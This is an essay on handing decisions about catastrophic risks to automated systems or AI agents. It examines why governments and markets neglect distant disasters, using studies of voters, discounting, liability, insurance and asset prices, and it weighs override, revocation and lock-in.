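# Delegating decisions about catastrophic risks to automated systems

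## The decision, the delegate and the argument for handing over

A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills or ruins people on a vast scale, such as a severe pandemic, a nuclear war or the impact of a large asteroid. Governments hold most of the powers to prevent and respond to such events. They pay for vaccine research and asteroid surveys, license dangerous work and order evacuations. Critics say elected governments and markets neglect these disasters because they are rare and distant, while the costs of prevention are immediate and often fall on influential people. One proposed remedy is to transfer some decisions from officials to automated systems, which might range from a formula in a statute to an AI agent.

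Definitions of "vast" vary. When the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, presented the 2008 essay collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, it counted 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage as a global catastrophe. It excluded an earthquake that kills 10,000 people and declined to set an exact threshold between the two. Existential risks are the catastrophic risks that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The U.S. Code uses the term only for human extinction.

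The loss of humanity's potential is harder to define than extinction. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) point out that nobody can list the threats to that potential without first saying what it is, and people disagree about it. Under one influential definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe. An automated system instructed to minimise existential risk would therefore rely on someone's definition of humanity's potential.

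### Three decisions and one calculation

The decisions at issue fall into three kinds. One is how much to spend on prevention. This decision recurs with every budget, and a later budget can correct it. It also requires comparing hazards, because money spent on asteroid surveys cannot be spent on virus laboratories.

Another decision is whether to stop a dangerous activity, such as a line of research or a type of weapon. An identifiable group usually loses from stopping and fights it, but stopping is sometimes possible. Cremer and Kemp recall that the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon as a weapon in the Vietnam War, and that a 1976 treaty against hostile weather modification seems to have curtailed further research.

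The last decision is how to respond to a warning. Time is short, perhaps minutes for a nuclear warning system or weeks for a new virus, and the decider can err by acting on a false alarm or failing to act on a real one. The response may also do damage. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters in which deaths rose with the number of emergency provisions the executive used, even after accounting for the disaster's size and severity. This correlation doesn't show that using the provisions caused the deaths, because governments may use more of them when matters are already worse in ways the study did not measure.

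To compare dangers of such different sizes, analysts multiply. Risk, as Baum (2009), in a review of the same essay collection, puts it, is generally the product of probability and magnitude. Suppose, purely for illustration, that some disaster has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening in any given year and would kill 10 million people. The expected loss is then

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times 10{,}000{,}000 = 10{,}000 \text{ deaths a year.}$$

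In almost every year the number of deaths is zero, and a minister who serves for four years has a 99.6 per cent chance of never facing the disaster. If she pays for a programme that halves the danger, it saves 5,000 lives a year in expectation, but anyone who learns only from years without a disaster sees its cost and no benefit. Even over a century, the programme raises the chance of avoiding the disaster only from about 90 per cent to about 95, which is too small a difference for any audit of results to tell a good programme from a useless one.

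The weak point in the calculation is the 1 in 1,000 estimate. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss drops to 1,000 deaths a year, and a century without a catastrophe is compatible with either figure. Cremer and Kemp object that expected value is hardest to apply rigorously when probabilities are low and poorly known, as they usually are for catastrophic risks. Very large stakes can also outweigh every other consideration. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that even the tiniest reduction of existential risk has more expected value than saving a billion lives. A person can refuse to act on that conclusion, but a program that follows the calculation as instructed will act on it.

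### Four kinds of delegate

The principal is the person or body, such as a parliament, a minister or a company board, that has the right to decide and may hand it over. The delegate is the person, agency or system that receives the decision. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, stresses that delegation transfers authority and responsibility as well as dividing up work, and that somebody must answer for the outcome. Legislatures already delegate to people, for instance in central banks and health agencies. There are four kinds of automated delegate, which differ in how much is left to decide once the principal has given its instructions.

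A fixed rule leaves nothing to decide later. A statute might send a set share of tax revenue to pandemic preparedness every year, whatever happens. An automated trigger carries out a fixed action when a measured quantity crosses a set threshold, as when a seismic sensor shuts down a reactor because the ground is shaking hard enough. The principal chooses the action and the threshold in advance, but not when the action will happen.

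An optimiser is a system that picks the action that scores best on a stated objective. For example, a health ministry could set the objective of minimising expected deaths, and a program could choose where to place fifty virus-testing stations around the country to meet it. In a less hypothetical example, Caputo (2025) suggests in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that an AI might reasonably decide how AI companies allocate their limited resources for red-teaming, which means attacking their own systems to find faults.

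An AI agent also chooses the steps. Given a goal, it gathers information, breaks the goal into parts and acts through whatever tools it has. An agent told to contain an outbreak might read hospital reports, order tests and close a border crossing, though nobody had listed those steps beforehand. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) treats such delegation as a bounded transfer: the agent receives a limited capacity to perceive, decide and act, and the principal keeps the authority that the mandate reserves. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a paper on access control for AI agents, describes delegations that hold only under stated conditions, expire on a set date or need joint approval from several principals.

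### Advice and authority

Any of the more capable systems could also serve as an adviser. Advice leaves the decision with a person, while authority means that the output takes effect unless someone intervenes. The U.S. Code already provides for advice on catastrophic risk. It gave the Secretary of Homeland Security a year from December 2022 to send Congress a report, and the Secretary must send another every ten years. Congress is free to ignore these reports, so an AI could write one in full without holding any authority. Caputo proposes a similar division for the thresholds at which an AI company must run a full safety evaluation. An AI could do the research and propose a threshold, and an accountable human might still make the final decision to accept or reject it.

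The division between a system that advises and a human who decides is easier to write down than to maintain. People tend to follow a machine's output even against other evidence, which is known as automation bias. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes supervised systems in which the machine supplies the framing, the alternatives and the default, and the human quickly endorses the result. The paper's test is whether that human has the time, information, incentives and engagement to contest the output. An official with four minutes to consider a single recommendation has authority in name only. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that institutions determine how a model's outputs come to have consequences, so the model's design alone cannot determine whether it advises or decides.

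An AI system's job title also doesn't show whether it has been given decisions to make. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a cabinet minister in charge of all public procurement, according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). Eleven months later, Rama was still saying that Diella would eventually help to monitor state purchases, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

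### The argument in seven premises

Applied to catastrophic risk, the argument for giving a decision to an automated delegate, with authority, runs as follows.

1. Existing institutions do too little about catastrophic risk.
2. The cause is their incentives rather than their ignorance.
3. An automated delegate can be free of those incentives.
4. It would decide well enough about rare events.
5. People could correct it if it did not.
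6. The transfer would be legitimate.
7. No milder remedy suffices.

Therefore the principal should hand the decision over.

Many people accept that institutions do too little about catastrophic risks without wanting machines to do more. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats* says that pandemics and other global risks caught the US government "flat-footed", and it backs a task force to study preparedness, which would address ignorance. In *Global Existential Risks*, Pielke also gives an explanation that has little to do with incentives. He argues that experts and officials attend to familiar hazards and neglect unfamiliar ones, and says that few of them had worried about pandemics for a long time before COVID-19. If he is right, better and more frequent reports might help a lot, and he recommends updating the American assessment every year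 or two.

The argument for handing over assumes that the problem is deciders' incentives, which can distort decisions through discounting, capture and time inconsistency. Discounting means giving a future gain or loss less weight than the same gain or loss now, and someone who faces an election in two years has reason to discount heavily. Capture is the steady shift of a public decision towards the interests of those it is meant to restrain. Time inconsistency means that the plan that seemed best in advance is no longer preferred when the time comes to carry it out. A government may sincerely resolve to close its airports at the first sign of a new plague, then find on the day that the losses are certain and the plague is only probable. More information would not fix any of these problems, which is why the argument relies so heavily on the premise about incentives.

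A machine has no political office to protect and nothing to gain from a bribe. Rama made this case for Diella, which he said would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism. IntelliNews reported that prosecutors have since opened an investigation into the government agency that developed it. *Against Against Handover*, an Astral Codex Ten essay about government in general, imagines an AI candidate for president that "has no wants of its own" and outdoes its human rivals on every measurable quality. But the premise is only that a delegate *can* be free of the bad incentives. Whether a particular delegate is free of them depends on its preference divergence, the gap between what it pursues and what the principal wants. This gap is an old problem with human delegates, and Tomašev and colleagues note that it can open in AI systems with no hidden agenda because the designers wrote down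 an imperfect objective.

Whether a delegate decides well enough depends on how well the institution it would replace decides. Caputo cites research in which algorithms made better bail decisions than biased or inattentive judges. Judges rule on bail often and soon learn who absconded, but a catastrophe may have no precedents to learn from. An automated system therefore has to work from a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about, such as seismic readings for danger to a city or a modelled death toll for the real one.

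Correction can mean override, a person's power to stop or reverse a single decision of the delegate, or revocation, the principal's power to take back the whole delegation. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes an ongoing choice between full delegation, which is cheaper to operate, and human involvement, which costs more but can keep one incident from setting off others. This works only if the choice stays available. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that dependence may grow until the practical options for contesting or replacing a system disappear. In that state, called lock-in, nobody can in practice change a delegation or its goals.

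Legitimacy is the right to make decisions that bind others, which is different from skill in making them. Astral Codex Ten treats the state as a service provider, and on that view a better provider has a strong claim to the job. Cremer and Kemp hold that the choice of which risks to run belongs to the people who will bear them. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to trade legitimacy for efficiency or security.

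The premise about milder remedies is the easiest to forget. These remedies include using the automated system only for advice, setting up an independent agency staffed by people, and holding the citizens' assemblies that Cremer and Kemp favour. There are many more alternatives to a handover for a pandemic budget than for the far larger question of who should control superintelligent AI. On that question, the blogger thezvi opposes a handover in *Being Against Handoverism* but finds the suggested alternatives worse or unstable, apart from not building such systems at all.

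The conclusion depends on all seven premises. Someone who gave each a 90 per cent chance of being true, and treated them as independent, should give about a 48 per cent chance that all seven are true. The premises are not really independent (for example, a delegate is easier to call legitimate if people can correct it), so the figure only illustrates how quickly modest doubts about each premise compound.

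The premises also hold more strongly for some decisions than for others. Tomašev and colleagues list features of a task that should govern how freely it is delegated, including how grave a failure would be, how easily someone can check the result, and whether the effects can be undone. A prevention budget is easy to undo, since next year's legislature can change the formula, but hard to check, as the century of quiet years showed. An order to stop a line of research can be reversed in law, though the laboratory may have lost its staff by then. For a warning, a sensor may measure the danger directly, which supports the premise about deciding well, but a response that takes effect in minutes leaves little time for override. The kind of delegate matters too, because a principal can read a fixed rule in full before adopting it but cannot review everything an agent might do. A person could consistently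 want a formula to set the pandemic budget and refuse to let any machine launch a missile.

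## Why voters and governments neglect distant catastrophes

The argument for delegating decisions about catastrophic risks to automated systems begins with the claims that existing institutions do too little about these risks and that bad incentives are the cause. Low spending on a distant danger doesn't prove either claim. There are good reasons to give a loss a century from now less weight than the same loss this year, and a government that spends little for those reasons isn't neglecting the danger.

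### When a distant loss deserves less weight

Discounting works like compound interest in reverse. At an annual discount rate *r*, a loss *L* that arrives in *t* years has a present value of

$$PV = \frac{L}{(1+r)^t}.$$

The choice of discount rate largely determines the choice of policy. At an annual rate of 1 per cent, a loss of 1 trillion dollars in 100 years is equivalent to a loss of about 370 billion dollars today. At 5 per cent the equivalent is 7.6 billion, and at 7 per cent it is just over 1 billion.

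Economists defend a positive rate in several ways. Future people will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. There may be no future people, in which case protecting them achieves nothing. And people simply prefer good things sooner, which economists call pure time preference. A standard formula adds these up:

$$r = \delta + h + \eta g$$

Here *δ* is pure time preference, *h* is the yearly chance that nobody will be left to benefit, *g* is the growth of income per person, and *η* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. Suppose *h* is 0.1 per cent, *g* is 1.5 per cent and *η* is 1. With no pure time preference, the discount rate is 1.6 per cent and the trillion-dollar loss is worth about 200 billion dollars today. Adding 3 per cent of pure time preference raises the rate to 4.6 per cent and reduces that value to about 11 billion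 dollars.

Growth is a sound reason to discount the cost of replacing a bridge, but a poor reason to discount a catastrophe that would end that growth. If the survivors are poorer than people today, growth (*g*) is negative and the formula gives their losses extra weight.

The risk of human extinction justifies discounting future benefits only slightly. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley combine published estimates to get a 17 per cent chance that nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or AI will kill at least 5 billion people in the next century. Even if every such event killed everyone, this risk would justify a discount rate of only about 0.2 per cent a year.

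Pure time preference is harder to defend when the people who prefer the present will not bear the loss themselves. In *Democratic Reform, Intergenerational Justice and the Challenges of the Long-Term*, the political philosopher Simon Caney starts from what people owe their contemporaries and then asks whether there is any reason to treat future people differently. Being born later does not seem to be such a reason.

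Government agencies also argue from opportunity cost that preventing a loss of 1 trillion dollars a century from now is worth at most 7.6 billion dollars today, because that sum invested at 5 per cent would grow to 1 trillion by then. This argument holds only if somebody sets the money aside, and even then the money could not compensate the people killed.

### Neglect at the government's own rates

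These disputes matter less if prevention is worth funding even at the discount rates governments already use. Shulman and Thornley run a standard American cost-benefit analysis at 7 per cent, the highest rate in the federal guidance they cite. They also conservatively assume that all the costs come immediately and the benefits arrive only after ten years.

Their package includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, measures against nuclear war and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than 400 billion dollars over a decade and to cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Since the world will have fewer than 9 billion people, each American's chance of dying in such an event is at least 5 in 9. To put a price on lives, US agencies look at what people pay for small reductions in their own risk of death,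 or how much extra they demand for dangerous work. The Department of Transportation's lowest figure is 7 million dollars per life saved. For 330 million Americans the benefit is then

$$\frac{0.001 \times \frac{5}{9} \times 330{,}000{,}000 \times 7{,}000{,}000}{1.07^{10}} \approx 650 \text{ billion dollars.}$$

Shulman and Thornley round down in their calculation and get 646 billion. About 80 per cent of that, 517 billion, goes to living Americans, so the package passes even if future generations are given no weight.

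The weakest figure is the reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. On these cautious figures, the package breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points, so if 0.1 is even a modest overestimate, the costs could exceed the benefits. With the department's main value for a life and a 3 per cent discount rate, the package would break even at about 0.025 points.

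One of their footnotes gives a more robust version of the argument, which doesn't require forecasting an unprecedented event. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated 16 trillion dollars, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century, which suggests a risk of 1 per cent a year. Cutting that risk by a fifth is worth 32 billion dollars a year, slightly more than the roughly 30 billion that the pandemic part of the package costs.

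Longtermists, who are particularly concerned that humanity's distant future goes well, often argue for preventing catastrophes by pointing to the vast number of people who might one day live. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments don't need this argument and couldn't use it anyway, because it would also demand sacrifices that most citizens would reject. If they are right, governments harm living voters by doing too little to prevent catastrophes, and we need to explain why those voters tolerate it.

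### Short terms, missing votes and faint feelings

An elected official has to fund prevention now but may be out of office by the time it brings benefits. When David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, was asked in 1981 about the long-term funding of public pensions, he reportedly saw no reason to use up "a lot of political capital on some other guy's problem in 2010", according to Caney.

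MacKenzie, Setälä and Kyllönen (2025) observe in *Democratic Institutions and Future Generations* that a politician who wants re-election has reason to serve present-day voters, since future generations can't vote. This can't explain all of the neglect, though, if four-fifths of the benefit in Shulman and Thornley's calculation goes to people alive today. The Conversation's *A new politics of time* quotes a defender of democracy who considers attention to actual citizens a virtue, because it protects them from zealots who demand great sacrifices for a better future.

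Voters may also doubt that later governments will finish what the current one starts, and they have had reason to. After Hurricane Betsy struck New Orleans in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the city's levees. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, recount that the completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008. The work was still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005.

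Large numbers don't move people much either. Caney draws on psychological research in which vivid images of suffering prompt action but abstract evidence, such as a graph of projected sea levels, mostly doesn't. Evidence about future disasters is almost all abstract. People also get used to conditions that worsen slowly. But the effect of these tendencies is easy to overstate. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, cite research in which people dismissed uncertain future consequences much less when considering environmental policy than when considering their own money, so someone who saves too little for retirement may still want the government to build a levee.

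Finally, successful prevention is hard to see. To give a government credit for a flood that did little damage, voters would have to know how bad it would have been otherwise, which they don't need to work out when they give it credit for a relief payment.

### What American voters rewarded

Healy and Malhotra looked for these effects in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For counties across almost the whole United States, they matched election results with disaster damage and with federal spending on relief and preparedness in the three years before each vote. They compared each county with itself over time and removed the effects of anything that influenced the whole country in a given year. This let them test whether the president's party did better than usual in a county after federal spending there had been higher than usual.

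Raising disaster relief from 1 dollar to 10 dollars per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there, at a cost of roughly 27,000 dollars per extra vote. Only payments to individuals had this effect, not grants for collective purposes such as clearing debris. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Federal spending was consistent with these incentives, averaging 3.05 billion dollars a year on relief and 195 million on preparedness from 1985 to 2004.

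Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about 7 dollars of damage within one four-year election cycle and about 15 dollars in all, after allowing for interest and the decay of the projects. Other writers often repeat the 15-dollar figure, but it is an average over past projects, and the next dollar will achieve less if the government picked the most urgent ones first. The estimate is also imprecise, with a reported standard error compatible with anything from about 1.60 to 13 dollars of prevented damage per cycle. Preparedness pays for itself across that whole range, but neglecting it looks much less serious at the low end.

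Some of the results fit poorly with the usual explanation based on short electoral cycles. Spending in the final year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years. Voters also ignored preparedness projects that began and ended within a single presidential term, so a president who finished a flood barrier before the election got no more credit than one who left it to a successor.

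Most of these disasters were also far from catastrophic. The database includes any event that caused at least $50,000 in damage, and nearly every county had one in the run-up to nearly every election. If voters give no credit for preventing disasters this familiar, they are unlikely to give any for preventing an engineered pandemic.

Voters do sometimes back prevention after a shock. In 2006, a year after Katrina, Californians approved 4.1 billion dollars of borrowing for flood control with 64 per cent of the vote, although engineers had been warning about the levees before the hurricane. The interest may not last. Late that year 30 per cent of New Orleans residents put repairs to levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008 only 2 per cent named hurricane protection as their top concern. (The two questions differ, so the real decline was probably smaller.)

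### Indifference or ignorance

Healy and Malhotra concluded from election returns that voters want disaster relief and not prevention. Gilens and colleagues think the returns don't support this conclusion, because they can't show what spending people would reward if they knew about it. In 2021, Gilens and colleagues asked 2,932 American adults which kind of disaster spending the government should prioritise, and 69 per cent chose prevention while 20 per cent chose relief. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention. A second survey in 2023, when COVID-19 had faded from the news, gave similar results.

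Gilens and colleagues then described governors seeking re-election who had or had not raised disaster spending, and told respondents that any increase had meant higher taxes and cuts elsewhere. Raising spending on prevention improved a governor's prospects 3.3 times as much as raising spending on relief. To check whether people also vote this way, they looked up state ballot measures. Voters approved 82 per cent of legislative referendums on disaster preparedness, compared with 75 per cent of all legislative referendums over a similar period.

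This evidence isn't decisive. The survey respondents came from an online panel, not a random sample. The comparison of ballot measures rests on eleven referendums, some of which followed a disaster. More importantly, the survey told people what each governor had spent, which real voters seldom know. This suggests how both studies can be right. Voters may favour prevention but fail to reward it because they hear about relief in the news but not about prevention.

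Whether voters are indifferent or uninformed, a levee earns an incumbent no votes, but the two explanations call for different remedies. Indifference is some reason to take the decision away from the politicians who answer to voters, while publicity might be enough if voters are only uninformed. Gilens and colleagues also cite evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention, a mistake that better polling could correct.

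A third possible explanation is that voters distrust politicians' motives for spending on prevention. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty 2019) presents a formal model in which voters are fully rational and know that incumbents spend too little on prevention. They still re-elect them at very high rates, and would punish an incumbent who spent more. This happens because politicians have private information about their own motives. A voter who can't tell a public-spirited project from a self-serving one may read a large prevention budget as a bad sign. Publicity alone wouldn't solve this problem. However, respondents in the 2021 survey did not find the risk of misspent money a very compelling reason to prefer relief.

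### When people vote on the future directly

In these studies, governors make policy decisions between the voter and the outcome. *Cooperating with the future*, by Hauser, Rand and colleagues, describes an experiment in which participants made the decisions themselves. Groups of five played as successive generations. Each generation found a pool of 100 units, and each player could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or less, the pool refilled for the next group; otherwise, every later group got nothing. After each generation there was an 80 per cent chance of another.

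When players chose individually, 68 per cent cooperated by taking 10 units or fewer, yet only 4 of the 18 pools that went on to a second generation survived the first. None reached the fourth generation. In another 20 games, players voted on how much each person should take, and everyone received the median amount. All 20 pools survived in every generation.

Simple arithmetic explains much of the gap. Suppose that cooperators take 10 units and everyone else takes 20, so that one greedy player is enough to exhaust the pool. If 68 per cent of players cooperate and groups of five form at random, all five members will cooperate about 15 per cent of the time. Under median voting three cooperators are enough, so the same population saves the pool about 81 per cent of the time. Voting also raised the share of cooperators to 88 per cent, presumably because nobody had to fear being the only one to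 hold back. With that share, the chance of saving the pool rises to almost 99 per cent.

The vote had to bind every player to work. Hauser and colleagues also tested a vote that bound three players and left two free. In simulations based on the players' choices, 1.5 per cent of pools lasted 15 generations under this rule, compared with 84 per cent when the vote bound all five. This is discouraging for dangers that cross borders, because some governments can stay out of any agreement.

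The players had an easier problem than real electorates because they knew exactly how much they could safely take and what would happen if they took more. Nobody knows how much dangerous research the world can tolerate. Still, the result fits the ballot measures. Prevention does reasonably well when people vote on the policy itself, but they seem less willing to reward a politician for it.

This partly supports the political scientist Michael MacKenzie, who disputes the common view that democracies are inherently short-sighted. MacKenzie's doctoral thesis, *Future Publics* (2013), traces that view to short electoral cycles, voters' immediate concerns, powerful interests and the absence of future people. In a later book with the same title, MacKenzie argues that each of these problems has a democratic remedy, and that a more inclusive and deliberative democracy would be more farsighted. MacKenzie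 and colleagues add that the bias towards the present varies between democracies, which would be odd if elections themselves caused it.

Rulers who never face a competitive election are free of the electoral cycle, but also of the cooperative majority that saved the pool in the experiment. There is little evidence from actual countries on whether such rulers neglect distant catastrophes less. Hauser and colleagues report that, across 128 countries, the more democratic ones have more sustainable energy policies, even after controlling for income, inequality and corruption. This is a correlation between two indices and concerns energy, not pandemics or war, so it can't show that democracy causes foresight, but it also doesn't suggest that abolishing elections would help.

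### Remedies that leave the decision with people

Several countries have tried giving future people a spokesman. Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993. Israel had a Commission for Future Generations from 2001 to 2006. Hungary created a parliamentary commissioner in 2008. The Fidesz party took power in 2010 and the next year passed a law that abolished the post and assigned responsibility for future generations to one of three deputies under a general commissioner for rights. Britain's Sustainable Development Commission lasted from 2000 to 2011. A 2015 act established a Future Generations Commissioner in Wales. According to Caney, the commissioner's role includes advocating for future people when public bodies make decisions.

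An advocate can speak for people who have no vote, but ministers can still decide against them. The politicians the office is supposed to restrain can also close it if a majority finds it inconvenient, as the Hungarian case shows. FDSD, a charity concerned with democracy and sustainable development, argues that such offices would be harder to dismiss if they involved the public and drew support from many different communities.

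Citizens' assemblies bring together ordinary people chosen by lot to study a question. Their members do not face re-election and have enough time to learn what a levee or a vaccine programme would achieve, so they avoid the short-term pressure of elections and much of the ignorance that Gilens and colleagues blame. But assemblies do not by themselves constrain later governments, and if an assembly only advises, the minister who receives its report still faces the same voters.

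Governments may also be able to make prevention visible enough to earn votes. In the late 1990s the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in preparing for disasters. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the chosen counties may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The programme reportedly helped to limit the earthquake's damage.

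## Why markets underprice catastrophes

Private companies create some of the worst dangers, for instance in nuclear plants and virus laboratories. The law usually tries to make them careful by charging them for the harm they do to others. A company that expects to pay for all the damage it causes has a financial reason to prevent it, even if voters don't demand it. This incentive is too weak for catastrophes, because the damage can exceed everything the company owns, which is the most it can pay.

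### A firm can lose only what it owns

A firm is judgment-proof if it can't pay in full what a court orders it to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this affects the incentive to avoid liability. Someone with $30,000 has the same reason to avoid a liability of $100,000 as one of $30,000, since either would take everything they have.

Take an invented firm worth $1 billion, whose plant has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of harm. A safety measure that costs $50 million would halve that chance. The expected benefit to society is

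$$(0.01 - 0.005) \times 100 \text{ billion} = 500 \text{ million dollars,}$$

which leaves society $450 million better off after the cost. But the firm has only $1 billion to lose, so its own expected benefit is

$$(0.01 - 0.005) \times 1 \text{ billion} = 5 \text{ million dollars.}$$

The firm would have to spend $50 million to save $5 million, so it declines. Its managers can know these numbers exactly and still make this choice. This is the clearest support so far for the premise that bad incentives, not ignorance, cause the neglect.

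A richer firm would buy the safety measure, but how much it must own depends on the law. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was, and the measure is worth buying once the firm owns $10 billion. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took too little care. If courts treat the measure as the required level of care, buying it removes the firm's liability, so $5 billion of assets is enough. But a careful firm then pays nothing for the danger that remains, so it has little reason to consider whether the plant should exist at all. Limited assets also distort that decision. In Shavell's example, an electric utility that owns $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because most of those losses would fall on other people.

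### Why insurance does not close the gap

In principle, an insurer could restore the missing incentive, because it would have to pay for the whole disaster and so would charge for the full risk and offer a discount for a safer plant. But the firm doesn't want the policy, because most of the premium would cover losses it could otherwise leave to its victims. A fair premium for $100 billion of cover at a 1 per cent risk is $1 billion, which is everything the firm owns, and 99 per cent of that premium would pay for such losses. In Shavell's model, a firm that cares only about its average financial outcome never buys insurance against a loss larger than its assets.

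Insurers also have a reason not to sell catastrophe insurance. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 sites, each with a 1 per cent annual chance of a $1 million loss. If the accidents are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year and will rarely pay more than $20 million. If a single event would instead cause the losses at every site at once, the average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer will typically pay nothing for decades and then owe $1 billion. Unless it has kept that much in reserve, it can't pay all the claims and is judgment-proof as well.

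An insurer needs to estimate the probability of a loss to set a premium. Insurers have long records of house fires but none of engineered pandemics. If the chance could be either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, one fair premium is ten times the other. In late 2025 several American insurers, including Great American and W. R. Berkley, asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Insurers could have reason to do this even without expecting a catastrophe, because thousands of businesses may rely on the same AI model, and one fault could produce thousands of ordinary claims at once.

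The law sometimes limits what a company can lose. The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957, caps American nuclear operators' liability for an accident. In return, operators must carry insurance and contribute to a common pool, which helps victims more than the right to sue a bankrupt utility would. But the operator pays nothing for harm above the cap, just as it would pay nothing for harm that exceeds its assets.

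### Making firms pay in advance

One remedy is to make insurance compulsory. The hypothetical firm would then owe a premium of $1 billion, or $500 million with the safety measure, so it would spend $50 million on the measure. If the plant couldn't earn enough to cover the premium, the firm would close it, and society would probably be better off.

Compulsory insurance encourages care only if the insurer can observe how careful the firm is. Shavell imagines a utility worth $200 million that has to buy a $1 billion policy. If the insurer can't tell how well the utility trains its staff, better training won't lower the premium, and the utility may take less care than it did when its own $200 million was at stake. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) again finds that compulsory cover weakens the incentive for care in such cases. An insurer can check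 that a factory has sprinklers, but it would struggle to check an AI model that its developer doesn't fully understand.

The state could instead let only rich firms enter a dangerous business. Shavell objects that this excludes too many firms. A chemical plant might cause several million dollars of damage at worst but only $100,000 on average. A requirement to hold $2 million in assets would exclude firms that would willingly pay the $100,000.

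Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove carelessness, but the firm has no more money to lose. As the thresholds above show, strict liability can even make a poor firm less likely to take care than a negligence rule would.

Punitive damages after a catastrophe have no effect on a firm that is already bankrupt. They could work if courts imposed them after smaller accidents that revealed the same danger. Suppose the hypothetical plant also has a 10 per cent chance of a minor accident, and the safety measure halves that chance too. The measure would be worth buying only if a court would award about $900 million for the minor accident, however little damage it did. An award that large would nearly bankrupt the firm, and the court would have to be confident that the accident was a near miss.

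Direct safety regulation avoids the problem of limited assets, but Shavell points out that it is only as good as the regulator's rules, and that a firm obeying them still doesn't pay for the remaining danger. He also considers criminal penalties and parent-company liability, and suggests that a combination of imperfect remedies would work best.

Investors put a price on some disasters through catastrophe bonds. The buyer of a bond lends money at a high rate of interest and loses it if a specified disaster occurs. If the chance of that is 2 per cent a year, the buyer needs about 2 percentage points of extra interest to break even, so the market rate gives a rough public estimate of the danger. Most of these bonds cover hurricanes and earthquakes, which have long records and leave most of the world's investors unharmed. The World Bank tried the same approach with pandemics in 2017. A bond pays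 for repairs, but it encourages prevention only if the party that can prevent the disaster also pays the interest.

### Prices when nobody can collect

A bond that paid out after human extinction would be worthless, since nobody would be left to pay or collect. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) puts this formally. The price of an asset depends on what it will pay in each possible future and on how much people will value money in that future, which is zero after extinction. The risk therefore cancels out when an investor compares two assets that pay on the same date. If there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction before 2040, a share and a bond that both pay in 2040 each lose a tenth of their value, so the risk gives investors no reason to prefer one to the other.

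But the risk of extinction does affect the choice between money now and money later. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses this effect to infer what investors believe from inflation-adjusted interest rates. It relies on the formula that economists use to justify discounting, in which the rate rises with impatience, the yearly risk of extinction and economic growth.

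If impatience and the risk of extinction together add 1 percentage point to the interest rate, and each point of economic growth adds another, growth of 1 per cent gives a rate of 2 per cent. Growth of 30 per cent, a benchmark for AI that transforms the economy, gives 31 per cent. An extinction risk of 5 per cent a year would add about 5 points. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or dead, so borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates to attract savings.

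Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in a forum post, where they pointed out that 30- to 50-year interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would arrive. They consider share prices a worse guide, because faster growth raises future profits but also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them.

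The argument has two weaknesses. A rise in interest rates wouldn't show whether investors expected abundance or extinction, and rates might not rise at all. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca. In his model, AI raises growth from 2 to 11 per cent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi's explanation for this kind of result is that the gains may go to owners of risky assets, while the households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to consume less.

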